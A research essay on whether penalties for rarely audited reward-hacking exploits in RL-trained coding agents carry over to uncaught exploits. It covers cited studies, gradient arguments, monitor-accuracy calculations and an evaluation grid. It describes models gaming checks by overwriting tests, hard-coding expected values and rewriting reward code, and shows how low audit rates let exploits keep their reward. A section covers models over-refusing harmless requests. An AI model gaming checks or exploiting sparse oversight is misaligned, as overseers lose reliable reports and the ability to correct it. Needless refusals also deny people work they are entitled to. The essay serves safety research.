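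Honest work is evidence against only some of the wrong explanations, though. An honest Rust patch that keeps its reward is evidence against "avoid Rust", but not against "avoid overwriting tests in Rust", because the patch didn't overwrite any tests. Only a caught exploit in another language is evidence against that narrower explanation.

A training algorithm doesn't strike features off a list, either. It adds up pushes. Consider a policy that scores each output by adding up weights, one for each feature the output has. A penalty lowers each feature's weight in proportion to

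(1 if the output has the feature, otherwise 0) − (share of outputs that have it).

An incidental feature that occurs in half of outputs loses half a unit of weight if the caught output had it, and gains half a unit if not. An exploit that occurs in 5% of outputs loses 0.95 of a unit with each penalty. After one penalty, the changes to the 50 incidental weights move a new output's score up or down by about 1.8 units (one standard deviation), depending on how closely it resembles the caught output. Being an exploit lowers the score by 0.95. The incidental effect grows with the square root of the number of penalties, while the exploit effect grows in direct proportion, so the two are about equal after three or four penalties. After 50, the exploit effect is nearly four times as large.

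This suggests that learning to avoid surface features is mainly a problem with the first few penalties, unless those penalties make a feature so rare that later batches hardly contain it.

### Exploits that kept their reward

At a 1% audit rate, about 990 exploits go uncaught for every ten that are caught, and each uncaught one is rewarded. Ruling out every feature that sometimes appears without a penalty no longer works, because that would rule out the exploit itself. Separating the explanations requires comparing average rewards with and without each feature.

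Suppose the penalty is 200 and the first exploit caught is one of 100 exploits among 2,000 outputs. The caught output also loses its reward of 1, so the total loss is 201. The average loss is about 2.0 over the 100 exploits and about 0.2 over the 1,000 outputs in Rust. If the caught output was one of only 50 terse Rust patches about payments, the average loss over those 50 is about 4.0. If it was the only output that touched a particular file, the average loss for that file is the full 201. A critic that learned these averages would attribute the largest loss to the narrowest description of the caught output.

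More data reverses the order. Among 100,000 outputs with 5,000 exploits, 50 of them caught, the average loss per exploit is still 2.0. There are now 2,500 terse Rust patches about payments, of which about 1.25 are caught exploits, so their average loss falls to 0.1. Exploits in Rust have the same average loss as exploits in other languages, 2.0, so the averages give the model no reason to avoid only the Rust ones.

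An audit of one output gives information about other outputs only if there is some notion of similarity between them, such as shared features. Moya and colleagues, in their work on verifier errors, consider every way of labelling the outputs that passed the check "correct" or "wrong". An audit rules out the labellings that disagree with its verdict on the audited output. If 1,000 distinct outputs passed, there are 2^1000 labellings, and one audit rules out half of them without settling whether any of the other 999 outputs is correct. What the policy learns about those outputs depends on which outputs its network treats as similar.

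### Which explanation the update favours

The similarity that matters has an exact form, at least for a small update. If the algorithm penalises output i, the log-probability of another output j changes by approximately

learning rate × A × (∇log π(i) · ∇log π(j)),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The penalty lowers j if its gradient points in a similar direction to i's, raises it if the directions oppose each other, and leaves it alone if they have nothing in common.

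For the policy that adds up weights, the strength of a feature also matters. If the network represents one feature with twice the magnitude of another, a penalty moves its weight twice as far, and each unit of weight has twice the effect on the score, so the penalty changes later scores four times as much through that feature. Most of the penalty's effect can therefore fall on a feature that the network already represents strongly, whether or not that feature was the reason for the penalty.

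Researchers have studied similar effects in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Shortcut learning* means relying on a superficial feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal connection with the task. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and the related idea of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit easier features first. Simplicity bias can prevent the model from learning harder features, because once an easy feature predicts most labels correctly, the remaining error is small and the gradient is too weak to teach the model much else.

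Overwriting a test file puts the file's name in the transcript, which a network could easily detect. Hard-coding is harder to recognise, because a table of constants may be a cheat in one patch and a sensible design in another. To tell the difference, the policy has to relate the constants to the purpose of the ticket, whereas a terse report is much easier to detect. The model therefore seems most likely to learn to avoid a surface feature, such as terseness, when the exploit looks like ordinary work.

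What the policy can learn about a surface feature also depends on whether the feature belongs to the request or the response. Rust and payments belong to the request. An update can't make Rust tickets rarer, but it can change how the policy handles them, for instance by making it cheat less or decline the ticket. A terse report is part of the response, so the policy can learn to avoid it altogether. In group-relative training, every sibling answers the same request, so the update compares only responses, and the request can only affect when the learned behaviour applies.

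### Why the general lesson may be the easier one

The same preference for simple solutions is a reason to expect the model to learn the intended lesson. "Stop cheating in Rust" requires the same change in behaviour as "stop cheating", plus a condition on the language. If gradient descent favours simpler solutions, it should favour the general lesson over narrow versions of it. Honest outputs can't rule out those narrow versions, because they are as consistent with them as with the general lesson. "Avoid terse reports" is just as simple as "stop cheating", but the many honest outputs with terse reports that keep their reward are evidence against it.

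*Emergent misalignment* provides some evidence that models can learn general lessons more easily than narrow ones. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour then behaves badly on a much wider range of prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that train only a tiny add-on to the network. A model that misbehaved only on the training topic would fit the training data equally well, so the wider misbehaviour needs an explanation.

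Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data about as well while behaving better on broad questions. Using the model's internal activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before any narrow training, they could also predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. How far the effects of narrow training spread apparently depends a good deal on what the model had already learned to treat as related.

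How far a penalty generalises may also depend on how well the model knows the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used synthetic data with five domains and trained a well-behaved model to misbehave in one of them. The misbehaviour spread further to the other domains on tasks the model had already learned well, though the comparison covers only six tasks. If penalties work similarly, penalising an exploit would change behaviour in other domains most when the exploit relied on skills the agent had mastered.

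In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used gradients to identify exploits. They computed the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to small add-ons at five layers of the network. Policy updates use this kind of gradient. They compressed the gradients, scaled them to equal length and sorted them into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for an expert, read 16 responses from the middle of each cluster and decided which cluster contained the exploits.

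The clusters matched the true labels well, scoring about 80% on F1 for both logic puzzles and programming tasks. F1 combines the share of exploits found with the share of flagged cases that were exploits. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer, scored about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on the puzzles and 10% on the programming tasks. On mathematics problems, the gradients separated exploits from honest work before the difference was obvious in the text.

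If exploits have similar gradients, a penalty on one should make the others less likely, including those with different surface features. But each task in these experiments had a single loophole, such as a hint that contained the answer or a short list of options to guess from. The result shows that exploits of one loophole resemble one another, but not that overwriting tests and hard-coding answers have similar gradients, which must also be true for the model to learn the intended lesson.

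Other findings are a reason not to expect too much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the reason for the wide spread contested, and cites work in which the measured effect changed substantially when a different judge scored the same outputs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse the misbehaviour, in which a few examples of good behaviour seemed to erase it almost at once. However, the difference in response lengths between the datasets explained most of this recovery. When the lengths were equalised and the content kept, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

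Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour gives the model many consistent examples, while a rare audit gives it a few penalised exploits among many rewarded ones. So emergent misalignment shows that what a model learns can spread well beyond its training data, but it is weak evidence that what it learns from a rare penalty will.

### Surface habits in the response

Preference training is a cleaner test of surface learning because every training example has a label. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues analysed direct preference optimization for a policy that adds up feature weights. They proved that training generally puts weight on surface features even when those features have no effect on which response people prefer and the data is unlimited.

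Two features are enough to show how. Let θ_q be the weight on quality and θ_s the weight on a surface feature such as length. Suppose that preferred responses exceed rejected ones by 0.5 on average in quality and by 0.4 in length, and that the average product of the two differences is 0.3. (Both features have a mean squared difference of 1.) Apart from a constant factor, training settles where

θ_q + 0.3 θ_s = 0.5,

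0.3 θ_q + θ_s = 0.4.

The solution is θ_q = 0.42 and θ_s = 0.27, so length gets about two-thirds as much weight as quality. More pairs of the same kind make these averages more precise without changing them. The weight on length could be zero, but only if the average difference in length happened to be exactly 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the amount its association with quality would produce.

They then trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases when the correlation held in the test data, 74% when it was removed and 64% when it was reversed. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a companion essay, reports a training correlation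 of 0.99, which is far stronger than most incidental features would have. In a separate neural network, accuracy on reversed data stayed around 25% as the number of training pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with emojis. The safe response was the preferred one in each training pair, but the experimenters inserted emojis into both responses, usually more often into the safe one. At test time, the safe response usually had fewer emojis. The model picked the safe response only 59% of the time, even after training that included 500 randomly chosen corrective pairs, in which the responses were equally good but differed in emojis.

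These findings concern features that correlate with quality across the whole dataset, and more labels cannot remove that correlation. In audits, the equivalent is a feature such as a long struggle before the exploit. If a feature accompanied one caught output only by chance, more penalties do remove the correlation.

Reward models can introduce their own preferences for surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested preference models on pairs of responses, one of which had exaggerated length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models favoured the exaggerated response in more than 60% of cases. These features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) but a positive correlation with a strong reward model's labels (0.36 on average).

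*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to an audit with a penalty. A detector read a model's internal activations and sent suspicious responses to an expensive, reliable labeller. In the simulated labels, a truthful response was worth 1, a lie the detector missed was worth 2 and a lie it flagged was worth −1. A reward model learned from the resulting preferences, and the policy trained on its scores.

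The smallest policy, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Confessions often begin that way, so the opening probably correlated with truthfulness in the preferred responses. Many of the policy's templated responses were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it had learned a style that earned high reward whatever the content. The Llama models they trained, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly". This evidence comes from a language model's summary of common patterns. A firmer test would have removed the opening from truthful and deceptive responses and scored them again.

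Surface habits can also spread beyond the setting that produced them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

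The reward applied only when the prompt included the personality's instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same relative amount with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, a later model that never launched with the personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI argues that a rewarded habit can enter the model's outputs, which developers then reuse as training examples.

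This case involved a reward for a habit rather than a penalty, and the reward may have been applied thousands of times. But the evidence comes from large production models, while most of the other evidence comes from small ones. A verbal tic transferred in this case, but the same kind of transfer would help the intended lesson reach work that nobody audits.

### Harmless words that trigger refusals

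Features of the request can also become triggers. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this *over-refusal* with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language. For example, asking how to "kill" a Python process is harmless, but the same word appears in requests about violence.

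Part of the problem is that a few opening words can be enough to produce a refusal, whatever the request means. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an XSTest experiment on Olmo-3-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. When the experimenters started its answer with "I'm sorry", the model refused both safe and unsafe requests, including one about a Python process.

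Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful training prompts. One such prompt asked how to force open an office filing cabinet and take confidential papers. They removed the harmful part, leaving a request about accessing a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then reworded this request in three stages, each less similar to the original, until it asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office environment.

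An uncensored Llama 3 model was fine-tuned either on refusals alone or on a mixture weighted 20% to refusals and 80% to ordinary helpful answers. The table shows how often each version refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before fine-tuning | Refusals only | 20% refusals, 80% helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
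| Reworded further | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Most general version | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The last column is more informative because the fine-tuned model was also trained on many helpful answers. It still refused most requests that shared wording with the harmful prompts, and it refused less often as the wording became less similar. In a second model, the harmless questions it refused also had internal representations closer to the leftover wording than those of the questions it answered.

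Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general helpful examples with 248 that they had built from the leftover wording. The Llama 3 model's refusals then fell from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems and from nearly 100% to 59% on a hard test of harmless requests that sound harmful. But the model also answered between 2% and 8% of harmful requests, depending on the test, compared with at most about 1% before.

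General helpful examples don't teach the model that the penalty was for harmful intent and not for mentioning a filing cabinet, because few of them mention one. Audits raise the same problem. Thousands of honest Python patches do little to teach the agent that using Rust didn't cause the penalty on ticket 17. A few honest Rust patches to payments code would teach it more, provided their reward is higher than the algorithm's estimate.

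This experiment used supervised training, with a refusal as the correct answer to every harmful prompt. A rare penalty does not supply a correct answer, so it would probably produce weaker triggers than these, but they might form in the same way.

### A test that separates the lessons

The five lessons listed at the start, from not gaming at all to nothing that lasts, predict different behaviour on new tickets. A developer can separate them by preparing each test ticket in eight versions that combine three yes-or-no differences:

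- The agent can overwrite the test files, or the files are locked.
- The ticket has the surface feature (a fault in a Rust payments module), or the same fault is in a Python calendar module.
- The ticket carries a cue that an audit is likely, such as a note that an engineer will review the patch, or no such note.

The developer records how often the agent overwrites the files when they are open, and how well it does the work when they are locked. "Usual" means the rate before the penalties.

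| Files open | Rust payments | Audit cue | Do not game | Do not touch tests | Avoid surface feature | Game only if unaudited | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare | Usual |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rare | Rare | Rare | Usual | Usual |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rare | Rare | Usual | Rare | Usual |
| Yes | No | No | Rare | Rare | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| No | Yes | Yes | Normal work | Normal work | Worse work | Normal work | Normal work |
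| No | Yes | No | Normal work | Normal work | Worse work | Normal work | Normal work |
| No | No | Yes | Normal work | Normal work | Normal work | Normal work | Normal work |
| No | No | No | Normal work | Normal work | Normal work | Normal work | Normal work |

The fourth row is the most useful because exploits become rare there only if the agent has learned not to game or not to touch test files. The lower half of the table shows the harm when an agent learns to avoid a surface feature, such as declining Rust tickets it could have solved.

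The table doesn't show whether the model learned "do not game" or only "do not touch tests". To find out, the developer can lock the test files but leave the expected values visible, so that the only way to cheat is to hard-code them. An agent that has only learned to leave test files alone will still hard-code the values. The gradient-fingerprint experiments labelled responses by giving the model the same problem once with a correct hint and once with a wrong one, and classing a response as honest if the answer was right both times. The developer can detect hard-coding in a similar way, by replacing the visible values on a ticket with wrong ones. An honest patch will still pass a hidden set of correct tests, but a hard-coded one will return the wrong values.

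The number of trials needed depends on how low an exploit rate the test must establish. If the true exploit rate is r, the chance of seeing no exploits in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no exploits.

| Trials in one cell | Upper bound with no exploits | Upper bound with one exploit |
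|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

With 300 trials in each cell, the grid takes 2,400 agent runs. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the exploit rate is below 1% in all four open-file cells, each needs about 440 trials without an exploit. For comparing two cells, about 80 trials per cell give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 20%, but detecting a drop from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 per cell.

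The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tickets are 300 trials, but attempts at the same ticket tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 81 independent ones, and finding no exploits only bounds the exploit rate at about 3.6%. Finding none is also little evidence of a change if the agent never cheated on those tickets before the penalties, so the developer should run the same grid on the pre-penalty policy.

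Rust and payments are only guesses about what the agent might have learned. To choose better ones, the developer can read the caught exploits and look for features that most of them share. With ten caught exploits and 50 incidental features that each occur in half of outputs, about three features will appear in eight or more of the exploits by chance alone, and the developer can test these first. Another training run with the same settings would produce different caught exploits and probably a different three features.

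## Does a penalty on caught exploits carry over to exploits that were not caught?

Auditors who check 1% of outputs at random miss about 99% of the exploits. The penalty on ticket 17 does little good unless it also makes those other exploits rarer. Many of them are the same trick on other tickets. Others are less similar, such as hard-coding the expected values instead of overwriting the tests, cheating on a type of task that auditors never inspect, or misbehaving in work that involves no tests at all. In the experiments so far, a penalty carries over well to the same trick, but less reliably the more an exploit differs from the one caught.

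### When lowering one exploit lowers another

Moya and colleagues extend the comparison of gradients from single outputs to whole groups of outputs. Let P(C) be the probability that the policy produces an exploit of the kind auditors have caught, P(U) the probability of any other exploit, and P(G) the probability of a correct output. A penalty moves the parameters against the gradient of P(C). For a small step, the probabilities change by

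change in P(C) = −step × |∇P(C)|²,

change in P(U) = −step × ∇P(U) · ∇P(C),

change in P(G) = −step × ∇P(G) · ∇P(C).

The penalty always lowers the probability of caught exploits, but it can raise or lower the probability of uncaught exploits and correct work. Uncaught exploits become less likely only if their gradient points in a similar direction to that of caught exploits, so that a step along either gradient makes both more likely. Correct work also becomes less likely only if its gradient is similar to that of caught exploits. These formulas cover only the penalty. Uncaught exploits also keep earning reward, which pushes their probability back up.

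The earlier example of the stuck agent shows how hard the condition is to meet. The agent's probabilities were 0.5 for overwriting the tests, 0.3 for hard-coding and 0.2 for honest work. The gradient of the probability of overwriting with respect to the three scores is therefore (0.25, −0.15, −0.10), and the gradient for hard-coding is (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06). Their dot product is −0.063, and because it is negative, penalising overwriting made hard-coding more likely.

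We can add one more parameter to the network, and each unit increase in it raises the scores of both exploits by w points. This crudely represents a network that treats both as ways of faking a pass. The parameter adds 0.006 × w² to the product, which becomes positive once w exceeds about 3.2. A penalty on one exploit therefore lowers the other only if the network represents what they have in common more than three times as strongly as what separates them.

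The total exploit rate can fall even when the condition fails. In the earlier example, it fell while hard-coding became more common. A developer therefore has to measure the uncaught kind of exploit separately to find out whether a penalty carries over to it.

### Lowering exploits without lowering correct work

Exploits often resemble correct work because both have to pass the check. Moya and colleagues first studied this in contextual bandits, simple tasks where the policy picks one response from a fixed list. Each of eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 exploits and 16 responses that failed the check. In one version, responses that passed averaged 4 on one feature, and those that failed averaged 0. On a second feature, exploits averaged +1 and correct responses averaged −1.

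If the three groups start out equally likely, a penalty on the exploits lowers their probability about four times as fast as it lowers that of correct responses. The penalty acts mostly on the first feature, which exploits and correct responses share. The remedy is to calculate the gradient of the pass rate and remove the part of the penalty that points along it (a *projection*). The remaining penalty acts almost entirely on the second feature and leaves the pass rate unchanged for a small step, so any probability the exploits lose goes to correct responses. However, it lowers exploits only about a third as fast as the full penalty.

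Training followed this pattern for a policy with fixed features and for a small neural network. The ordinary penalty at first lowered both exploits and correct responses, while the projected penalty lowered exploits and raised correct responses throughout. In these runs the auditors had labelled every exploit.

In a more direct test of uncaught exploits, auditors labelled the same subset of responses throughout training, and Moya and colleagues measured all exploits, including those outside the subset. Exploits remained common when the subset was small and fell to near zero in the neural network when it was larger. But a smaller subset also made the correction weaker, because its strength was not adjusted for coverage. The exploits may therefore have survived because the penalty was too weak, rather than because it pushed in the wrong direction.

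They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer, but the check covered only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table shows results on new combinations of rules and inputs, averaged over five runs.

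| Training | Passing responses audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Group-relative training alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With ordinary penalty | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projected penalty | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With ordinary penalty | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With projected penalty | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the passing responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection helped early, with 85.0% correct after five rounds against 65.6% for the ordinary penalty, but it did not improve the final result. The ordinary penalty did not lower correctness at any recorded round, so the early loss of correct work appeared only in the bandits.

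This is good evidence that a penalty carries over to the same trick on other prompts. But the task had one simple exploit, which was easy to remove for several reasons. The model had already seen worked solutions and answered 30.5% of prompts correctly before reinforcement learning began, so it could already solve some prompts without the exploit. Every correction was also at least as large as the ordinary training step, even when auditors had caught few exploits in that batch. At a 1% audit rate, a run of this length would include about three audits.

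### One loophole, many penalties

In larger experiments, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeetCode problems. The model could exploit a loophole by writing its own `run_tests` function, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. A *monitor*, an automatic detector, penalised the responses it flagged as exploits. Unlike an audit, it checked every response, but it made mistakes. If a monitor misses exploits at random, the policy faces much the same odds of being penalised as under random audits.

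Wong and colleagues trained ten runs for each setting. Penalties of half the reward for a correct answer did not reduce exploiting at all, and neither did monitors that flagged only the clearest cases. Stronger and more frequent penalties did suppress it, but at the strongest setting, which also scaled the penalty with the monitor's score, 40% of the runs ended up producing almost nothing but wrong answers. The largest penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer, and training divided advantages by their standard deviation, so the results leave open what a rare and very heavy penalty would do.

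They also simulated monitors of known accuracy by randomly flipping correct labels. Exploits became less common as accuracy rose. A short calculation explains why accuracy alone doesn't settle the outcome. A correct answer earned 3.0, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flagged response lost 3.0. If the monitor is right with probability a, an exploit earns 3.5 − 3a on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns

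0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a),

because the monitor also flags some honest work by mistake. Honest work pays better only when s exceeds 2(1 − a).

| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for an exploit | Success rate at which honest work pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | Above 20% |
| 80% | 1.1 | Above 40% |
| 70% | 1.4 | Above 60% |

Wong and colleagues estimate that the model solved about 35% of problems when exploiting rose sharply, which gives an honest attempt an expected reward of about 1.25 under the 90% monitor. On the hardest problems, where the success rate is close to zero, exploiting earns more reward even under that monitor. Easier problems should therefore reduce exploiting. Without a monitor, all ten runs exploited when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, compared with six of ten when it could solve 49%.

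### Why correct answers can keep an exploit alive

A developer who detects an exploit can either penalise the output or exclude it from training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which came out of the first round of this work, reports that the best interventions nearly matched training in an environment without the loophole. In that round, which had three runs per setting, a perfect detector held exploits to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with exclusion. When the detector made random errors, exclusion failed more often than penalties. Across all levels of accuracy, exploits exceeded 20% in four exclusion runs and one penalty run. However, exclusion left the model about 2.3 percentage points better at coding, probably because penalising wrongly flagged responses discourages good code.

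Exploits can become more common even when a perfect detector removes every one of them from training, because some correct answers also define `run_tests`. These answers would have passed anyway, so the detector does not count them as exploits, and they keep their reward. By the end of training without any protection, 79% of responses to new problems were exploits and another 14% were correct answers that also defined `run_tests`.

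Suppose the policy solves 20% of the problems and defines its own `run_tests` in half of its responses, whether or not its solution is right. Among 100 responses, 50 define the function, of which 10 are correct and 40 are exploits. Of the other 50, 10 are correct and 40 are honest failures. A pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5.

| Treatment of the 40 exploits | Average reward with the function | Average reward without it |
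|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward for passing | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Excluded from training | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Scored as failures | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Given −2.5 | −1.3 | 1.1 |

If exploits are excluded, every remaining response that defines the function is correct, so defining the function looks like a reliable sign of success. If the algorithm recomputes the average reward without the excluded responses, the total push towards defining the function is still a third as strong as with no intervention. Scoring exploits as failures removes the push, and scoring them below failures reverses it. Once defining the function is widespread, any response that does so and gets the solution wrong becomes an exploit.

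The habit matters for rare audits too, since Li and colleagues found the same function in most correct responses after random audits. The coding agent might overwrite the test files on a ticket it has also solved properly. If an auditor restores the original tests, the patch passes them and the agent keeps its reward. Because the rewarded work included overwriting the tests, the agent becomes more likely to do so on the next ticket it cannot solve. To prevent this, the auditor would have to penalise the unauthorised change to the tests as well as any failure it conceals.

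### From one trick to another

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early test of whether training a model not to use one exploit also makes it less likely to use another. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery of a user's political views. The models then occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, although they had never been trained to do so. Retraining them not to game the early tasks made this rewriting rarer but did not eliminate it.

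More recent experiments can help compare how exploiting spreads with how restraint spreads. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used the arithmetic puzzles that Li and colleagues later adopted. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were exploits, and then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a check that they could cheat. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up exploiting in 96% of its responses, always by changing the test file so that the check returned "true".

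They then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The exploit here was hard-coding answers to the visible tests, which the models had not practised in training. The table shows exploits as a share of solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Model | Original model | After both stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

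Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the check. Another language model labeled the exploits, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Training the first model with penalties for exploits brought exploiting on the puzzles below 20%. On HumanEval, exploiting fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. The original rate was 3%, so the largest penalty prevented about two-thirds of the increase. On a set of LeetCode problems, exploits fell from 14% to 3%. This is the most direct evidence that a penalty on one exploit can reduce a different one, because the penalty was for tampering with files and the measured exploit was hard-coding. This is close to the difference between an agent that has learned not to game the check and one that has only learned to leave the test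 files alone.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. First, the penalties applied from the start of reinforcement learning, so the penalised model practised exploiting much less than the unpenalised one. Its lower rate on HumanEval could mean that restraint carried over, or that it had formed less of an exploiting habit. A better test would train the model until it exploited almost everywhere, measure its behaviour on HumanEval, and only then add penalties. Second, the measure falls if the model solves more problems honestly, which the penalised model probably did.

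The mild penalty reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.25, still more than the 0 for an honest failure. It worked because the model could learn to produce correct answers, which earned more than penalized exploits. But a program that compared files detected every exploit, so none went unpunished.

A detector can also work in domains it was not trained on. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The exploiting model became more sycophantic after practising exploits in code, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. An auditor trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others. This is generalisation by the auditor, however, and the policy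 may still need penalties in each domain.

### Whether restraint should spread as far as exploiting

Exploiting does not always spread as widely as it did in Countdown-Code. In 2026, researchers trained two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments with many loopholes. Both learned to exploit the loopholes and went on exploiting in new environments, sometimes with tricks they had not used before. One model, for example, did long calculations before a timer started. In other environments, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up when it failed, even though a better one was available. Their behaviour in tests of general character barely changed.

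The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned specific tricks and only a weak general tendency to look for more. Penalties would then have a narrower effect than Countdown-Code suggests. If overwriting tests and hard-coding answers are separate tricks, removing one leaves the other, whereas a penalty on either should weaken both if they come from a single disposition. The two results are compatible if the general tendency depends on the training, since Countdown-Code offered only a couple of ways to cheat, while the larger models practised many. The failures may also reflect how persistently the models searched more than what they were inclined to do.

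There are reasons to expect restraint to spread further than exploiting. To cheat in an unfamiliar environment, a model has to find a loophole, which the larger models often failed to do, but it can do honest work or admit failure anywhere. Developers have also usually trained these models to be honest in other contexts, so a penalty may only need to revive a behaviour the model already has.

But without audits, the reward favors exploits over restraint. In Countdown-Code, the initial training data contained only about 190 exploits, yet most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that did not exploit without those examples learned to exploit with them. The check rewarded each new exploit, so reinforcement learning amplified a small initial tendency. A small tendency towards restraint is not amplified this way, because on a ticket that nobody audits, admitting failure earns 0 and a successful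 exploit earns 1. Further training therefore erodes the restraint wherever audits are absent.

Partway through training in the experiments with the larger models, the researchers added a very strongly worded instruction never to exploit the environment. Exploits and reward both fell at first, but soon rose again because exploiting still earned reward. An instruction is different from a penalty, but both have to counteract the same reward.

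### From chat to agentic work

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about possible exploits and trained it on coding environments that the company had used in production. The model learned to exploit them and then misbehaved in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. The researchers then applied standard safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked with tools over several steps.

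The safety training did not target exploits, and it scored every answer instead of an occasional one, so the result is about how good behaviour spreads in general. Still, it came from a production training setup and a strong intervention, and the improvement did not carry over from one kind of task to the other. This is a reason to doubt that penalising the 40-ticket agent on short, easily audited exercises would be enough to stop exploits in long projects. Safety training on more varied prompts was more effective, as was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting is acceptable.

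### When auditors catch one exploit in a hundred

Moya and colleagues audited at least a quarter of the passing responses, and Khalifa and colleagues penalised every exploit. But at a 1% audit rate, uncaught exploits of the penalised kind keep almost all of their reward, and kinds the auditor doesn't recognise may keep all of it. For example, an auditor might always catch an overwritten test file but mistake a table of hard-coded values for a sensible design.

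Suppose both exploits are equally common, each earns 1 when it passes, and an honest failure earns 0. With a penalty of F, overwriting tests earns 0.99 − 0.01 × F on average. Let k be the similarity between the two exploits' gradients, where 1 means that a push on one moves the other just as far and 0 means that it has no effect. Hard-coding becomes less likely only if

k × (0.01 × F − 0.99) > 1.

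| Penalty F at a 1% audit rate | Average return from overwriting tests | Similarity needed to reduce hard-coding |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | Impossible |
| 200 | −1.01 | 0.99 |
| 299 | −2 | 0.50 |
| 999 | −9 | 0.11 |

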